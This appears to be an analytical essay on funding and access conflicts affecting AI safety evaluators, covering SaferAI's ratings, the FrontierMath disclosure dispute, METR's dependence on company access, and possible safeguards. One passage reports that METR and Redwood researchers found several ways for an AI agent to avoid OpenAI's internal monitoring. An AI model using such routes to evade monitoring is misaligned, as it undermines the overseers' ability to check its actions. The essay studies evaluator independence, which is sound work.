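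So far, Anthropic's critics in the safety community do not sound influenced by its money. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. But most of the staff's shares were still locked that month, so these critics were not putting much existing funding at risk. Their views are more useful as a baseline. If the same people are noticeably gentler in 2029, after their organisations have received large gifts, the essay's argument will be much more convincing.

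Shares can also affect what employees say. Jacob Coxon, who resigned before his Anthropic shares vested, told Axios that he had nothing more to gain if the company's valuation rose. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that others who resigned over safety from AI companies, particularly Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and his warning could have lowered their value.

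### SaferAI and a donor with two interests

SaferAI, a non-profit, rates how well twelve AI companies manage risk, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and has commented on the rating method. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes these ties and reports that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

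Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7, which is not what one would expect if Tallinn's investment had biased the ratings in the company's favor. The article reports three downgrades, but these scores show only two.

The falling score is good evidence against simple favouritism, but weaker evidence that the rater is independent of Tallinn. As an investor he gains from a good rating, but as a donor he wants AI development to slow down, and a harsh rating helps with that. A rater trying to please him could therefore reasonably choose to be strict.

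Anthropic also came first in the ranking every time. It may have had the best policies, which would surprise few people in the field. But a rater with a slight preference for Anthropic could give every company a low score and still rank Anthropic first. Someone could test for such a preference by removing the companies' names from their published policies and asking unconnected experts to score them on the same 65 criteria.

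### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch was holding back for checking.

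Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. In January 2025 Epoch admitted that it had made a mistake and said it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems.

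This is one of the few cases in which a funder demonstrably controlled what an evaluator could publish. OpenAI controlled the disclosure, but there is no sign that it asked Epoch for a particular result. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had reported. There were innocent reasons that could explain the gap, since OpenAI had used more computing power and the two tests covered different sets of problems. Still, Epoch published a result that was unflattering to a company that had paid it, three months after an embarrassing dispute about its independence.

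The dispute may have helped, because an evaluator whose honesty is in question has a strong reason to show that it will publish bad news. The situation would be more worrying without outside scrutiny.

### METR and access dependence

METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million to METR's predecessor in 2022, but METR has since found donors beyond the usual AI safety funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. Judged only by its funding, it is probably among the most independent evaluators in the field.

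Even an evaluator with ample independent funding needs AI companies' cooperation to do its job, a problem called access dependence. A researcher who wants to test an unreleased model has to ask its developer, and METR has acknowledged that no law obliges companies to give outside testers the access they need. The developer can turn an evaluator away, limit what it sees, or restrict what it publishes.

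An evaluator that depends on a company for access can end up withholding a finding even if it cares only about the public. Suppose a tester finds what looks like a serious flaw and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is real. Publishing would carry a 20% risk of losing access to the company's models. With access, the tester expects to find two real flaws a year for the next three years. On average, publishing now would reveal 0.6 of a real flaw but lose 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 future ones. The tester therefore has good reason to keep quiet, as would any other tester with the same estimates.

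The calculation changes if retaliating would hurt the company. Customers, officials and staff would notice if it shut out a well-known evaluator after a critical report. If that cut the risk from 20% to 5%, the expected loss from publishing would be only 0.3 of a future flaw, and the tester should publish. Reputation therefore protects METR much better than it protects a new group whose exclusion nobody would notice. It also protects better against open exclusion than against quieter measures, such as less time with each model.

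METR's reports from autumn 2026 suggest that it can criticise companies and keep working with them. In October it published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, after two researchers, from METR and Redwood, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI had given them deep access and later extended its monitoring.

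In November METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much the company's AI research had sped up. The criticism came two weeks before the share sale, when bad publicity could have been expensive. At the same time METR published its own estimate of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

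Anthropic's reason is plausible, and many safety researchers would accept it. It is also convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect. Readers can't judge whether the stated reason or the trade secrets mattered more without seeing the redacted evidence. They have to trust METR's description of that evidence, and METR could only describe what Anthropic let it see.

These reports show that some critical findings are published, but not how many are softened or left out, because readers can't tell when an evaluator has toned down a sentence. Companies that expect to do badly may also never invite METR to evaluate them, which would make the companies it does write about look worse than the ones it doesn't.

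### What safeguards could prevent

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard and would have solved most of the FrontierMath problem. The mathematicians could have made an informed decision about whether to take part, and readers would have known to ask who had seen the answers. OpenAI would still have seen them, though. Disclosure also works best when readers have other sources. A newspaper can discount one rating agency and quote another, but if the same few donors support all the evaluators, every report will carry much the same disclosure.

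Recusal, which means keeping people with a conflict of interest out of a decision, does more than disclosure because it changes who decides. Critics on the EA Forum have complained that Open Philanthropy's policy didn't require recusal and left it to decision-makers to take relationships into account. A strict rule would often be awkward in a small field. Suppose a grant needs approval from two people on a team of three specialists, and each independently has a 40% chance of a close tie to any given applicant. At least two of them would be free of such ties for only about 65% of applications. For the rest, the funder would have to bring in someone who knew less about the subject or let a conflicted person vote.

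Recusal would have been even harder to apply to the OpenAI grant, because Karnofsky had the closest ties and was also going to sit on the board. Open Philanthropy could have asked an outsider to check the decision and sent someone else to the board, but it would have lost some of the closeness that it thought made the grant worthwhile.

Funders can also give away the financial interest that creates a conflict. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that Coefficient will pass on future equity from those investments to the foundation, which buys mosquito nets and has had Coefficient's support for 15 years. Coefficient's own budget would then benefit much less from favouring a company it has invested in. The recipient is well chosen, because a malaria charity doesn't evaluate AI companies and can't favour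 them.

Some of the interest remains, since Coefficient presumably wants its former grantee to do well. The commitment also covers only Coefficient's own investments, not shares owned by the donors it advises. Those shares will probably be worth far more once Anthropic's staff can donate.

The Astralis Foundation refuses money from AI companies. Such a rule is easy for outsiders to understand, and it prevents a company from threatening to withdraw a grant. If the rule covers only corporate gifts, though, it still allows money from a founder's personal foundation or from an employee whose savings are all in one company's shares. Extending it to those donors would exclude most of the new money, and an evaluator that did so might have to stay small while less scrupulous competitors grew.

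As a compromise, evaluators could accept donations from AI company staff only after the donors have sold their shares. Publishing something that hurt the share price would then not reduce the gift. Donors could also pay for several years in advance, so that they couldn't cancel if a finding angered them. Neither rule would stop donors from choosing evaluators they already like. Letting people with no stake in the companies choose the recipients would help more with that problem.

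None of these rules about money would help an evaluator get into a laboratory. Berger told Smith that with AI companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", but philanthropy can't force a company to admit evaluators. A contract could specify before testing starts what the evaluator will see and who decides on redactions, and an independent referee could inspect the redacted material. The company could still refuse to sign the next contract. Only a legal duty to admit outside testers would prevent it from refusing, and it would then matter a great deal who picked the testers.
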